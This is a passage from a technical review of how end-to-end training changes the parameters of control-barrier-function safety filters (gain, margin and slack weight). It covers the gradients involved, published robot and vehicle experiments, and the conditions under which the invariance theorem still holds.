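With a high-order barrier, the task loss can push one gain up and another down. For the braking vehicle, the filter requires $u \ge -(k_1+k_2)\,\dot d - k_1k_2\,d$. Raising $k_2$ lowers this bound at a rate of $\psi_1 = \dot d + k_1 d$, which is never negative inside the region that the theorem covers. Raising $k_1$ lowers it at a rate of $\dot d + k_2 d$, which can be negative, in which case the bound rises. With the vehicle 4 m from the wall and closing at 2 m/s, gains of $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 0.25$ require braking at 1.5 m/s², and doubling $k_1$ increases this to 2.5 m/s². A loss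 that is lowest at the nominal action then raises $k_2$ but lowers $k_1$ toward 0.5, below which this vehicle is outside the covered region. Once $k_2$ passes 0.5, the loss raises $k_1$ too.

### The margin

With a margin $m$, the condition becomes $L_f h + a^\top u + \gamma h \ge m$ and the shortfall grows by $m$. Differentiating the closed form gives

$$\frac{du^*}{dm} = \frac{a}{\|a\|^2}.$$

A larger margin moves the action along $a$, away from the nominal action, so training on the same loss shrinks the margin. Adding a margin of 0.5 m/s to the example at 2 m, with the gain back at 1, changes the filtered command from $-2$ to $-1.5$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is 1.5, and its derivative with respect to the gain goes from $-2$ to $-3$. The gain derivative grows in magnitude because the margin makes the filter move the action further from the nominal one.

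The derivative does not contain $h$, so the effect persists at the boundary. At the wall, the filter with this margin commands a retreat at 0.5 m/s while the policy still commands an approach at 3 m/s. The derivative of the loss there is 3.5, more than twice its value at 2 m. The loss therefore reduces the margin fastest near the boundary, where the margin is the only protection against an unmodelled push.

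The task loss can push the margin below zero, because at 2 m the filter keeps intervening until the margin reaches $-1$. A negative margin permits $\dot h < 0$ at the boundary, so a trainable margin needs a lower bound that the gradient cannot cross.

### The slack weight

With the quadratic penalty $\tfrac12 w\varepsilon^2$ and no margin, the violation and the derivative of the action are

$$\varepsilon = \frac{|r|}{1 + w\|a\|^2}, \qquad \frac{du^*}{dw} = \frac{|r|}{(1 + w\|a\|^2)^2}\,a.$$

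A larger slack weight moves the action further from the nominal one, which raises the task loss, so training lowers the weight and the violation grows. In the example at 2 m, where the shortfall is 1 m/s, a weight of 10 leaves a violation of 0.09 m/s and a weight of 1 leaves 0.5 m/s. The decline speeds up at first because the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight rises from 0.0075 at a weight of 10 to 0.125 at a weight of 1. At the wall, where $r = -3$, the filter with a weight of 10 still lets the vehicle move toward the wall at 0.27 m/s.

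With a linear penalty $w\varepsilon$, by contrast, any weight above 1 in this example removes the violation completely and receives no gradient. If the weight is below 1, the filter corrects by exactly $w$, and the loss pushes the weight down to zero. A very large fixed weight, like the one Cheng and colleagues chose, would not be pushed down even if it were trainable.

Lowering the slack weight does not affect the barrier condition if the slack is on the stability condition, as in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) softens the barrier condition itself, so that agents satisfy it as well as their control limits allow, and acknowledges that this loses the safety guarantee. The paper accepts this because it uses the filter to analyse how far each agent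 departs from its desired control, not to design a safe controller.

For a loss that is lowest at the nominal action, and a state where $h \ge 0$ and the filter intervenes, the three parameters compare as follows:

| Parameter | Change in $u^*$ per unit increase | Direction of training | Effect at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain $\gamma$ | $-h\,a/\|a\|^2$ | Up | None |
| Margin $m$ | $a/\|a\|^2$ | Down, past zero if unbounded | Same as elsewhere |
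| Slack weight $w$ | $\lvert r\rvert\,a/(1+w\|a\|^2)^2$ | Down, toward zero | Persists while $r < 0$ |

All three changes make the filter intervene less, but only the rise in the gain leaves the condition at $h = 0$ intact.

### Why the policy does not take up the correction

A designer might expect joint training to teach the policy to propose safe actions, which would remove any reason to loosen the filter. The gradient prevents this at the states where it matters. Differentiating the closed form with respect to the nominal action gives

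$$\frac{\partial u^*}{\partial u_{\text{nom}}} = I - \frac{a\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2},$$

and multiplying this matrix by $a$ gives zero. At 2 m and a gain of 1, nominal commands of $-3$ and $-10$ m/s both come out of the filter as $-2$, so a small change to either leaves the task loss as it was.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing, meaning that many unsafe actions map to the same safe one and earn the same reward. It illustrates this with 50 policy updates at one fixed state of a quadrotor balancing task. With the filter inside the policy, the action did not improve in the direction perpendicular to the safe boundary and never reached the best safe action. When several constraints are active at once, the gradient is lost in several directions. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*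 (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding loss of rank for its safe action sets and notes that training can stall indefinitely if the whole gradient lies along the lost direction. Both papers use safe sets from reachability-type calculations instead of barriers, but they project onto the nearest safe action as barrier filters do.

Their filters had no trainable parameters, so the part of the gradient that didn't reach the policy had no effect. In joint training, that part still reaches $\gamma$, $m$ and $w$. At a state where the filter intervenes, these are the only parameters that can reduce the immediate loss along $a$. Slack is a partial exception because it lets a fraction $1/(1+w\|a\|^2)$ of the gradient along $a$ through to the policy. With $\|a\|=1$, this is 9% at a weight of 10 and half at a weight of 1.

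The usual remedy is to penalize the size of the correction by adding $c\,\|u^* - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2$ to the loss. Walter and colleagues use this penalty to restore a gradient in the lost direction. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with a suitable remedy of this kind, a filter inside the policy could match or outperform one that the learner treats as part of the environment. But the penalty is the same loss that raised the gain above. In the example at 2 m, its gradient is twice as large for the gain as for the nominal command, and each unit of gain loosens the limit by 2 m/s. With equal step sizes, training ends at a nominal command of $-2.8$ m/s and a gain of 1.4. The looser filter closes four-fifths of the shortfall, and the more cautious policy closes one-fifth. For the penalty to train only the policy, the designer has to stop its gradient from reaching the filter's parameters.

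### Forces in the other direction

An imitation loss can reverse the push because it is lowest at the demonstrated action, not the nominal one. Zhang and Tron trained filter gains for a drone that a human flies with a force-feedback joystick. The joystick renders the difference between the filtered and commanded actions as a force, but the filter never changes the drone's command. After a flight, the operator replays the recording and marks a few moments where the force should have been stronger or weaker. Training then fits two gains per type of obstacle.

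In a test with a real drone, the operator wanted more force near one obstacle, none near another and less near a third, and the learned gains reproduced this pattern. In simulation, the squared error against the operator's wishes fell by 19% with one pair of gains for all obstacles and by 23% with separate pairs for the two most informative types. Zhang and Tron left out moments when no constraint was active, and added a weak pull toward the original values and an upper bound. If the filter had controlled the drone directly, the request for no force near the second obstacle would have weakened it.

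A loss over the whole trajectory can also oppose the push, because an action that looks good now may be expensive later. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, train a policy through a fixed barrier filter at every step of a trajectory, on systems with up to 1,200 state dimensions. In their analysis, the gradient with respect to the action at time $t$ is $\nabla_u \ell + g^\top p$. Here $\ell$ is the running cost and $p$, the adjoint, measures how a small change in the present state affects all later costs. Applied to a trainable gain, this gives

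$$\frac{dJ}{d\gamma} = -\int \frac{h}{\|a\|^2}\,a^\top\big(\nabla_u \ell + g^\top p\big)\,dt$$

over the times when the filter intervenes. A high gain lets a car drive closer to an obstacle before the filter makes it swerve. To move sideways by the same distance in half the time, the car needs four times the lateral acceleration. If the loss contains squared acceleration, summing it over the swerve gives eight times the cost. The adjoint carries this cost back to the moment when the filter allowed the fast approach, and if it outweighs the time saved, the gain falls.

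The closing-gap vehicle shows how such costs can balance. Let it start at 4 m with a nominal command of $-3$ m/s, and let the loss add up the remaining gap plus $c$ times the squared speed. For gains of at least 0.75, the total is

$$J(\gamma) = \tfrac83 + 12c + \frac{1.5}{\gamma^2} - \frac{4.5\,c}{\gamma},$$

which has its minimum at $\gamma = 2/(3c)$. With $c = 1/3$ training settles at a gain of 2, and with half that price on speed it settles at 4. The price on speed thus determines how cautious the filter is, although the loss says nothing about safety.

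The later cost does not necessarily change the gain. The policy may instead learn to steer early enough that the filter rarely intervenes, which leaves the gain where it was. The car then drives well in familiar situations, but its filter is still loose.

The most direct way to counter these effects is to add an explicit safety term to the loss, but the result depends on what the term measures. Suppose the loss in the example at 2 m also includes a penalty of $C$ for each m/s of violation. With the gain fixed at 1, the slack weight settles at $C/(1-C)$ if $C$ is below 1, and rises without limit otherwise. If the gain is trainable too, the penalty pushes it further up, because loosening the condition shrinks the violation without any change in the policy. The penalty lowers the gain directly only where $h$ is already negative. It can also lower the gain through the adjoint, when a slower approach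 would avoid states in which the actuator limits make a violation unavoidable.

In *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025) observed a gain falling when the training cost included a heavy penalty on slack in the plan. Their controller plans six steps ahead, and a network sets a separate gain for each obstacle, defined as the fraction of $h$ that the system may lose per step. Before training, the simulated vehicle hit a moving obstacle. After training, the gain for that obstacle was lower, and the vehicle slowed earlier and passed safely. A version with a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps, lowered the gain less, passed closer to the obstacle and achieved a lower total cost (14,026 against 15,194). Training also changed the planner's terminal cost, and Dzhumageldyev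 and colleagues did not repeat the experiment without the slack penalty, so the penalty may account for only part of the fall in the gain.

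## What happened to the gain in systems trained on task performance

When training on a task loss raises the gain, the filter intervenes later and the system runs closer to the boundary of the safe set. This may only make the filter less conservative, if the old gain forbade safe actions, or it may remove protection, if the system now reaches the boundary too fast to brake in time. An experiment can distinguish these outcomes only on a system that a high gain could endanger, and in several published experiments no positive gain could have caused a collision.

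### Vehicles that can stop at once

Miao and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Their Lyapunov loss penalizes only slow convergence to the target. The training program simulates one second of motion in steps of 0.01 s and differentiates through the whole trajectory, including the quadratic program at each step. It updates a small controller network and a single gain. The barrier condition has no slack and no margin.

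| Setting | Mean error | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in training, gain fixed at 5 | 0.362 | No |
| Filter in training, gain fixed at 10 | 0.254 | No |
| Filter in training, gain learned (13.38) | 0.204 | No |
| Filter added only after training | 0.709 | No |
| No filter | 0.159 | Yes |

The last row gives the error when nothing keeps the robot away from the obstacle. Compared with that, the filter added 0.204 to the error at a gain of 5, 0.096 at a gain of 10 and 0.045 at the learned gain. The learned filter was therefore the least conservative of the three, but perhaps only because its gain was the highest. Miao and colleagues did not test fixed gains near 13 or higher, which might have done as well or better. They report the gain only at the end of training, so it is unclear how much the loss changed it.

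Training the policy through the filter made more difference than training the gain. A policy given the filter only after training had nearly twice the error of one trained through it with a fixed gain of 5. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar problem when they added a filter to an ordinary network after training. The network got stuck between two obstacles because the filter became active too late, while a controller trained with the constraints avoided the gap.

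A gain is a rate, so its size depends on the time scale of the task. A gain of 13.38 per second allows $h$ to fall tenfold in 0.17 s, and a gain of 5 per second allows the same fall in 0.46 s. These values may suit a trajectory that lasts one second, but they don't indicate the right gain for a slower task.

None of the filtered robots hit the obstacle, but a high gain could hardly have caused a collision here. The robot does not drift and stops as soon as the commanded speed and turning rate are zero, which makes it passively safe in Kim's sense. The filter also has no actuator limits, so it can command whatever correction the barrier condition requires.

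Zhao and colleagues used a loss that pushes the gain up even more directly. The loss is the mean squared difference between the controller's output and a nominal command that would drive the vehicle straight to the goal, through any obstacle in the way. The vehicle moves in a plane among three polygonal obstacles, and the controller sets its velocity, with each component limited to ±1. A network computes the multiplier for $h$ from the vehicle's position, replacing a constant gain.

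The jointly trained controller had an average cost of 226 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 95. A standard filter applied to the nominal command had a cost of 1,095 with a fixed gain of 0.1 and 379 with a fixed gain of 10. Zhao and colleagues also tested an optimal-decay filter, in which the quadratic program sets the gain at every step, with a penalty for departing from a reference value. Its cost was 574 with a reference of 0.1 and 379 with a reference of 10. None of these controllers violated a constraint, including the speed limits.

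Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower cost to less conservative actions, which bring the vehicle to the goal earlier and keep it closer to the nominal command. One would expect that effect from this loss. However, the cost comparison changes two things at once, since the fixed-gain filters corrected a simple formula and the learned multiplier worked with a trained network. Zhao and colleagues do not report the multiplier's values, so the costs are only indirect evidence that it rose.

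This vehicle can also stop at once, so avoiding violations is not much of a test. The paper's second test uses a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, but there the networks learned to reproduce a velocity command that was already safe. That is closer to imitation than to training on task performance.

### Systems with momentum

Miao and colleagues also trained a controller for a car that keeps moving when the controller does nothing. The car is fourth in a line of five, and the lead car's speed oscillates. The controller sets the fourth car's acceleration and has to keep its gap to the third car between 5.5 and 6.5 while avoiding collisions with the cars in front and behind. The barrier conditions have two stages, and Miao and colleagues describe each setting by a pair of numbers.

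With parameter values of 2 and 1, the car got stuck and training failed, probably because the program became infeasible. With 60 and 900, the car violated no safety constraint. Training produced values of 18.6 and 96.04, which kept the gap in the desired range more often than 60 and 900 did.

The fixed pairs match $k_1 + k_2$ and $k_1 k_2$, the coefficients in the braking vehicle's condition, with both gains equal to 1 for one pair and 30 for the other. Two gains of 9.8 would give 19.6 and 96.04, so the learned 18.6 may be a misprint for 19.6. If 18.6 is correct, no real gains produce the learned pair, because two real numbers with a sum of 18.6 have a product of at most 86.5.

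If both learned gains were about 9.8, the trained filter was stricter than the filter with gains of 30, which was already safe. The loss had no safety term, but intervening earlier improved task performance. Miao and colleagues explain that a high gain delays the response to the constraints. This helps when the target is close to an obstacle but can make the trajectory worse elsewhere.

*Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, gives clearer evidence that momentum can keep the gain from rising indefinitely. They kept the nominal controller fixed and trained only the filter. At the start of each run, a network takes the obstacle's position, size and orientation and the system's starting state, and outputs one gain for each stage of the barrier. These gains stay constant throughout the run. The loss is the sum of the squared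 distances to the goal over an eight-second trajectory.

The network has a built-in lower bound on each gain. In the notation of the staged barrier, with $\psi_0 = h$ and $x_0$ the starting state, it outputs

$$p_i = \max\!\left(\text{raw output}_i,\ \epsilon,\ -\frac{\dot\psi_{i-1}(x_0)}{\psi_{i-1}(x_0)}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. For the vehicle 4 m from the wall and closing at 2 m/s, the last term is 0.5 for the first gain, the same minimum that Xiao and Belta's result requires. A raw output of 0.3 becomes 0.5, and a raw output of 0.8 passes unchanged. At the bound, the gain no longer depends on the network's weights, so the loss cannot push it lower. The gain has no upper bound.

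During training, the program includes slack so that an infeasible step does not interrupt the simulation. The loss penalizes the slack to keep the network from relying on it. Ma and colleagues remove the slack during testing, which makes the barrier condition a hard constraint again. They rely on the invariance theorem for safety and do not report a collision rate.

The benchmark compared the learned gains with random gains that also satisfied the lower bound, over 200 runs per system. A correction takes longer to change the path of a quadruple integrator than that of a double integrator.

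| System | Loss with random valid gains | Loss with learned gains |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, one obstacle | 26.9 | 26.7 |
| Quadruple integrator, one obstacle | 34.3 | 32.2 |
| Double integrator, two obstacles | 62.3 | 40.6 |

With one obstacle and a double integrator, the choice of gain hardly mattered. With two obstacles, learning reduced the loss by about a third, although the network had trained on one obstacle at a time. Information about the obstacle also helped. In one quadruple-integrator test, the loss was 30.26 for the full network and 36.79 for a network trained with a single fixed obstacle.

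Ma and colleagues then scaled the learned gains of a quadruple integrator. The loss was 33.90 with the original gains, 37.85 when each gain was halved and 65.90 when each was tripled, so loosening the filter made task performance much worse. Tripling all four gains multiplies the coefficient of $h$ in the condition by 81, so the filter intervenes later and then has to correct harder. This probably causes a large detour, which raises the loss by adding distance from the goal. The effect of the later correction therefore outweighed the time saved by approaching fast, even though neither the loss nor the filter limited the size of the action.

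### Reinforcement learning inside predictive control

A predictive controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Barrier conditions can apply at every step of the plan. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Receding Horizon Control using Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, Sabouni, Ahmad and Giammarino (2024) trained a reinforcement-learning policy to set the parameters of such a controller for vehicles that merge from two roads. The resulting controller performed better than one tuned heuristically and produced far fewer infeasible cases.

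Dzhumageldyev and colleagues argue that this approach needs a lot of data because no gradient passes through the planner. In their own method, the planner's predicted cost serves as the value estimate in Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The basic rule for updating the parameters $\theta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\tau\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a), \qquad \tau = L + \zeta V_\theta(s') - Q_\theta(s,a).$$

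Here $Q_\theta$ is the planner's predicted cost for action $a$ in state $s$, $L$ is the cost of the step just taken, $V_\theta(s')$ is the predicted cost from the next state, $\zeta$ discounts later costs and $\eta$ is the step size. The error $\tau$ is positive when the cost turns out higher than the planner predicted. In practice, the researchers average the gradients from several steps and then update the parameters with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent.

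This rule pushes the gain in a different direction from a direct task loss. Inside the safe set, a higher gain loosens the constraints on the plan, so $Q_\theta$ falls or stays the same. The rule therefore lowers the gain when the cost is higher than expected and raises it when the cost is lower. Since $L$ includes a heavy penalty on slack, a violation missing from the plan makes the filter stricter. This may help explain why the gain fell for the moving obstacle that the untrained controller had hit.

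Dzhumageldyev and colleagues compared three ways to represent the class-K function. The first is an optimal-decay version, in which training adjusts the reference gain and the penalty for departing from it. The second uses a feedforward network to set the gain, and the third uses a recurrent network. In all three versions, training also adjusts the planner's terminal cost, which penalizes the position and speed at the end of the plan.

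| Version | Static obstacle: cost before and after training | Moving obstacles: cost after training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal decay | 21,712 → 7,156 | Not tested |
| Feedforward network | 21,892 → 6,627 | 15,194 |
| Recurrent network | Not tested | 14,026 |

For the static obstacle, the controller planned only one step ahead so that training would start from a poor policy. Before training, the optimal-decay controller drove straight up to the obstacle's boundary and slid along it. Training cut its cost by two-thirds, yet the two barrier parameters hardly changed. The improvement came mainly from the terminal cost, which made the vehicle move faster and turn before it reached the obstacle. After training, the feedforward version's cost was 7% lower than the optimal-decay version's, a much smaller difference than training itself made.

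The feedforward network's gain changed during a run. It fell at the start, which limited acceleration, then rose, which let the vehicle move faster. It fell again near the obstacle, rose after the vehicle had passed, and fell once more near the target, which prevented an overshoot. Training thus produced a gain that controlled speed for performance as well as safety.

In the moving-obstacle test from the previous section, the recurrent network also needed about 170 fewer training episodes than the feedforward one. Both trained controllers still contain slack, so the safety measured in these runs is not guaranteed.

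A reinforcement-learning policy can also keep adjusting the gains during operation. *Corridor-based Adaptive Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions for Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (Mohammad and Bezzo, 2025) presents a planner that draws an obstacle-free corridor around its path, with one barrier for each side. A trained policy changes the two gains at every step. Its reward favors fast progress and penalizes negative barrier values, solver failures and gains far from a preset value.

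Mohammad and Bezzo restrict the gains to between 0.05 and 0.25. In their tests, the lower value made the robot too cautious, while the higher value allowed more aggressive motion and still improved safety. The gains start at 0.25. *Soft Actor-Critic-based Control Barrier Adaptation for Robust Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, also starts at the upper end of its range to avoid conservatism. A fixed range prevents the reward from driving the gain up indefinitely, but the policy's safety still depends on the upper limit the designer chooses.

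The robot reached its goal in 200 of 225 simulated runs (89%), compared with 76% for the same type of planner without barriers. Mohammad and Bezzo trace all 25 failures to sharp turns, where the corridor's edges can cross and make the planning problem infeasible. They did not test a fixed gain, so the higher success rate could come from the barriers alone.

As a real robot approached a narrow corridor, both gains fell. One gain then rose while the other stayed low, which let the robot move toward one side of the corridor and away from obstacles on the other. Raising a gain can therefore help a robot avoid an obstacle if the corresponding barrier only marks the edge of a corridor.

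### Filters that the reward does not train

A filter can be differentiable without having trainable parameters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a simulated four-legged robot through a closed-form filter, but fixes the gain at 0.5, the safety threshold at 0.5 and the slack penalty at 1,000. The reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, updates only the policy and the estimate of future reward.

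The barrier does change during training. It is a network, called a safety critic, that predicts whether the robot will stay upright for a set number of steps. Its training labels record whether the robot fell, so the reward has no direct influence on it. The policy's loss also includes a small penalty on the difference between the proposed and filtered actions. This penalty resembles the correction penalty in the previous section, but here it can only change the policy and cannot raise the gain.

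Even with the gain fixed, the filter could weaken through its training data. As the policy improves, the robot falls less often, and a critic trained mainly on recent data may become less accurate at predicting which states lead to a fall. To protect against this, Ju and colleagues store unsafe examples separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them.

In tests with action noise and sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground, the robot generally succeeded more often than one trained by PPO alone or one with a conventional neural barrier filter. The critic's prediction horizon also affected how conservative the filter was. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance. At 50 steps, the filter intervened more, which reduced the reward and sometimes the success rate. The researchers chose the horizon by comparing separately trained systems and did not use the reward gradient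 to tune it.

*FAITH* (2026) trains a safety filter alongside a PPO policy and tests whether the two need to learn together. Freezing the finished filter and training PPO through it gave results similar to joint training in both test environments, with safety rates of 99.98% and 100%. When the policy's training left out the filter's effect, the policy did not adapt to the filter and earned less reward. As in the wheeled-robot experiment, most of the benefit seems to come from letting the policy adapt to the filter, which a fixed filter also allows.

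### Whether conservatism eroded

None of these experiments shows a trained gain causing a safety violation. But they do not establish that training safely removes conservatism, because none combines the three conditions that make a rising gain most dangerous: momentum, actuator limits and a training signal without a safety term.

| Experiment | Momentum | Actuator limits in the controller | Safety term in the training signal | Trained gain |
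|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues, wheeled robot | No | No | No | Above both fixed gains |
| Zhao and colleagues, planar vehicle | No | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Miao and colleagues, line of cars | Yes | No | No | Between the fixed settings |
| Ma and colleagues, integrators | Yes | No | Slack penalty | Better than half or triple the value |
| Dzhumageldyev and colleagues, moving obstacles | Yes | Yes | Slack penalty | Fell for the obstacle it had hit |
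| Mohammad and Bezzo, corridor | Yes | Yes | Penalties for violation and solver failure | Rose and fell within a fixed range |

The experiments on vehicles without momentum are consistent with training pushing the gain upward. Their filters became less conservative and nothing went wrong, but these vehicles could always stop. In the systems with momentum, the gain settled at an intermediate value or fell, either because late corrections worsened task performance or because the training signal penalized violations. The evidence from those systems doesn't support the claim that training erodes safety or the claim that it harmlessly removes conservatism.

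A more informative experiment would use a vehicle with limited brakes and train the filter's gain only on the time taken to reach a target. It would report the gain throughout training and compare the learned gain with larger and smaller fixed gains. Better task performance alone would not show that the filter had become less conservative. Chen and colleagues, for example, improve performance by removing the resting points that a filter creates beside obstacles.

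Counting interventions would not be enough either, since a filter may stop intervening because the policy has become safe or because the condition has become too loose. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two simulated locomotion tasks in which the filter was inactive because its condition was trivially easy to meet. The robots broke their speed limits throughout training, and the lowest barrier value in an episode averaged about −7.8 in one task and −18.8 in the other. The experiment would therefore also need to record the lowest value of $h$ in each run, using a barrier that training cannot change.

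## Which parameter changes the safety theorem allows

With an exact model and unlimited actuation, a first-order barrier filter keeps the same safe set invariant at any positive gain, because the class-K term vanishes at $h = 0$ and the gain only changes how the system moves inside the set. The theorem therefore still holds if training on a task loss raises the gain. This is consistent with the finding that the trained vehicles without momentum did not collide. The theorem does not allow the same freedom in changing the margin, the slack weight or the model, or in changing the gain when the barrier has more than one stage.

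### First-order gains that vary

The gain of a first-order barrier may even change during a run. If the filter enforces $\dot h \ge -\gamma(t)\,h$, integration gives

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,\exp\!\Big(-\int_0^t \gamma(s)\,ds\Big),$$

which is positive as long as the integral is finite. The gain may depend on the state, the time or a camera image, because the condition contains no derivative of it. Parwana and Panagou show that this freedom is useful. To bring the filtered action as close as possible to an arbitrary safe action, the class-K term has to depend on the whole state, and not on $h$ alone.

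The gain needs an upper bound. In the closing-gap example with a constant command of $-3$ m/s, a network that could set a separate gain at every distance would learn $\gamma = 3/d$, the gain at which the filter stops intervening. The barrier condition then becomes $u \ge -3$ everywhere, and a vehicle starting at 4 m reaches the wall in 1.33 s without slowing down. The gain is positive all the way, but its integral over that time is infinite. If the output layer caps the gain at 10, for example with a scaled sigmoid, the filter starts to intervene at 0.3 m and the vehicle never reaches the wall.

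### BarrierNet's theorem and its proof

BarrierNet's Theorem 8 extends the guarantee to gains that a trained network sets, for barriers of any relative degree $m$. The system has to start with $h, \psi_1, \dots, \psi_{m-1}$ all non-negative, and the filter has to satisfy $\psi_m \ge 0$ from then on. The proof works backward through the stages:

1. Every gain $p_i(z)$ is positive, so $p_i\,\alpha_i$ is still a class-K function, whatever value the network outputs.
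2. The enforced condition says that $\dot\psi_{m-1} \ge -p_m\,\alpha_m(\psi_{m-1})$. The right side is zero when $\psi_{m-1} = 0$, so $\psi_{m-1}$ cannot become negative.
3. Since $\psi_{m-1} \ge 0$ is itself a condition of the same form on $\psi_{m-2}$, that quantity stays non-negative too. Repeating the step leads down to $h \ge 0$.
4. With several safety constraints, the program contains one such condition for each, and the argument applies to all of them.

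*Verification of High-Order Control Barrier Functions by Computing Class K Functions* (2025) proves the last step for constant class-K functions by looking at the boundary of the joint safe set, where only the constraints that equal zero matter.

This proof does not use the training loss, so the theorem would cover an untrained network as well as a trained one. The theorem does assume that the program has a solution at every moment, which actuator limits can prevent. It also assumes that the program enforces the true $\psi_m$, including the terms for the gains' rates of change. BarrierNet's program omits those terms, which makes no difference at $m = 1$ but means that it does not enforce the true $\psi_m$ at $m \ge 2$.

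### What has to stay fixed or bounded

The theorem guarantees that the system stays in whatever set $h$ defines, so if training changes $h$, the filter may keep the system in a set that includes collisions. In Vo's thesis, the network outputs an offset $l$, and the barrier uses the distance from the obstacle's centre to a point $l$ ahead of the robot's centre. Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 0.3 m, the robot has a radius of 0.2 m and $l$ is 0.1 m, so the required distance is 0.6 m. If the network raises $l$ to 0.5 m but the required distance stays at 0.6 m, a state in which the two centres are 0.1 m apart counts as safe. The required distance has to increase with $l$, in this case to 1 m.

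Some constructions let the set change without ever leaving the intended one. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, merge several barriers into one:

$$H = 1 - \sum_s e^{-k_s h_s}.$$

$H$ can be non-negative only if every $h_s$ is positive, so for any positive weights $k_s$ the protected set, where $H \ge 0$, lies inside the intended one. Larger weights bring it closer to the intended set. Changing the weights can still leave the system outside the protected set. With two obstacles and both barriers at 2, lowering the weights from 1 to 0.3 reduces $H$ from 0.73 to $-0.10$.

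The model supplies $L_f h$ and $L_g h$, and *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) warns that if its parameters are wrong, the supposedly safe action may drive the system into the unsafe region. The task loss is a poor way to train these parameters. The estimate of $L_f h$ enters the shortfall $r$ in the same way as $\gamma h$, so a loss that is lowest at the nominal action pushes the estimate up, toward a model in which the vehicle drifts away from the wall by itself. Unlike the effect of a high gain, this error does not vanish at the boundary. Overestimating $L_f h$ by 0.2 m/s lets the vehicle drive into the wall at 0.2 m/s. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the model to measured motion.

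A network that learns the whole class-K function has to keep $\alpha(0) = 0$. If its output at zero is 0.5, the filter allows the vehicle to enter the wall at 0.5 m/s. A Lipschitz function with $\alpha(0) = 0$ is enough for invariance even if it decreases in places, because it never exceeds a fixed multiple of $h$. If the function is also strictly increasing, it is positive throughout the interior, so holding $h$ constant always satisfies the condition.

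The filtered controller has to be Lipschitz, and the simplest way to ensure this is to make the gains and the nominal action Lipschitz too. Otherwise, the equations of motion can have several solutions. For example, a vehicle whose distance $d$ from a wall follows $\dot d = -\sqrt{|d|}$ has zero speed at the wall, as Nagumo's condition requires, and could stay there forever. But $d = -t^2/4$ solves the same equation from the same starting point and passes through the wall. Networks with the usual activation functions are Lipschitz on bounded inputs, but a rule that switches abruptly between two gains is not.

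A margin has to be at least as large as the greatest effect that a disturbance can have on $\dot h$. If that effect can reach $\delta$ and the margin $m$ is smaller, the filter guarantees only

$$h \ge -\frac{\delta - m}{\gamma}.$$

With a push of 0.2 m/s, a margin of 0.1 m/s and a gain of 0.5, the vehicle can end up 0.2 m past the wall. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same principle in its proof, where a safety threshold based on the largest disturbance also covers every smaller one. The lower bound on the margin applies only at $h = 0$. Inside the set, the margin may shrink with distance from the boundary, because a margin of $\delta - c\,h$ has the same effect as a margin of $\delta$ with the gain increased by $c$.

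Slack acts like a negative margin whose size the program sets at each step, so the safety condition must remain a hard constraint. Parwana and Panagou allow slack only on the convergence goal, and Ma and colleagues remove their slack after training.

For a first-order barrier, the safety theorem allows training to change the nominal action, the gain and the weight matrix $G$, as long as $G$ stays positive definite and the controller stays Lipschitz.

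### The first gain and the starting states

With two stages, the theorem's guarantee covers only the part of the safe set where $\dot h + k_1 h \ge 0$, a region that depends on $k_1$. In *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026) simulated a point mass that moves toward a wall at 25 m/s. The wall is at 1 m, and the barrier requires the mass to stay beyond 3 m, so $h$ is its position minus 3 m. The gains are $k_1 = 4.5$ and $k_2 = 0.5$, and the filter can command any acceleration.

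| Starting position | $h$ at the start | Smallest $k_1$ that covers the start | Hits the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 7 m | 3.6 | No |
| 7 m | 4 m | 6.25 | No |
| 5 m | 2 m | 12.5 | Yes |
| 2 m | −1 m | None | Yes |

The third column comes from dividing the speed by $h$. The mass that started at 5 m hit the wall despite a positive barrier value, an exact model and unlimited brakes, because a first gain of 4.5 is too small for such a fast start. The mass that started at 7 m was also outside the protected region, but the 2 m between the required distance and the wall were enough to keep it from hitting the wall.

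Lowering $k_1$ in training therefore shrinks the set of states for which the filter guarantees safety. If the gains are constant, however, the larger of the two determines which starts are covered. The condition on the action contains only their sum and product, so exchanging them gives the same filter, which protects the region belonging to either gain. Moon and colleagues use this property in a proof for a nonlinear version of the condition. The lower bound that Ma and colleagues build into their network is sufficient to cover each start.

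### The missing derivative term

When $k_1$ changes during a run, the exchange no longer works, because only the first-stage gain gets differentiated. For the braking vehicle at distance $d$ from the wall, $\psi_1 = \dot d + k_1 d$. The product rule gives

$$\dot\psi_1 = u + k_1\,\dot d + \dot k_1\,d,$$

and inserting this into $\dot\psi_1 + k_2\,\psi_1 \ge 0$ yields

$$u \ge -(k_1 + k_2)\,\dot d - (\dot k_1 + k_1 k_2)\,d.$$

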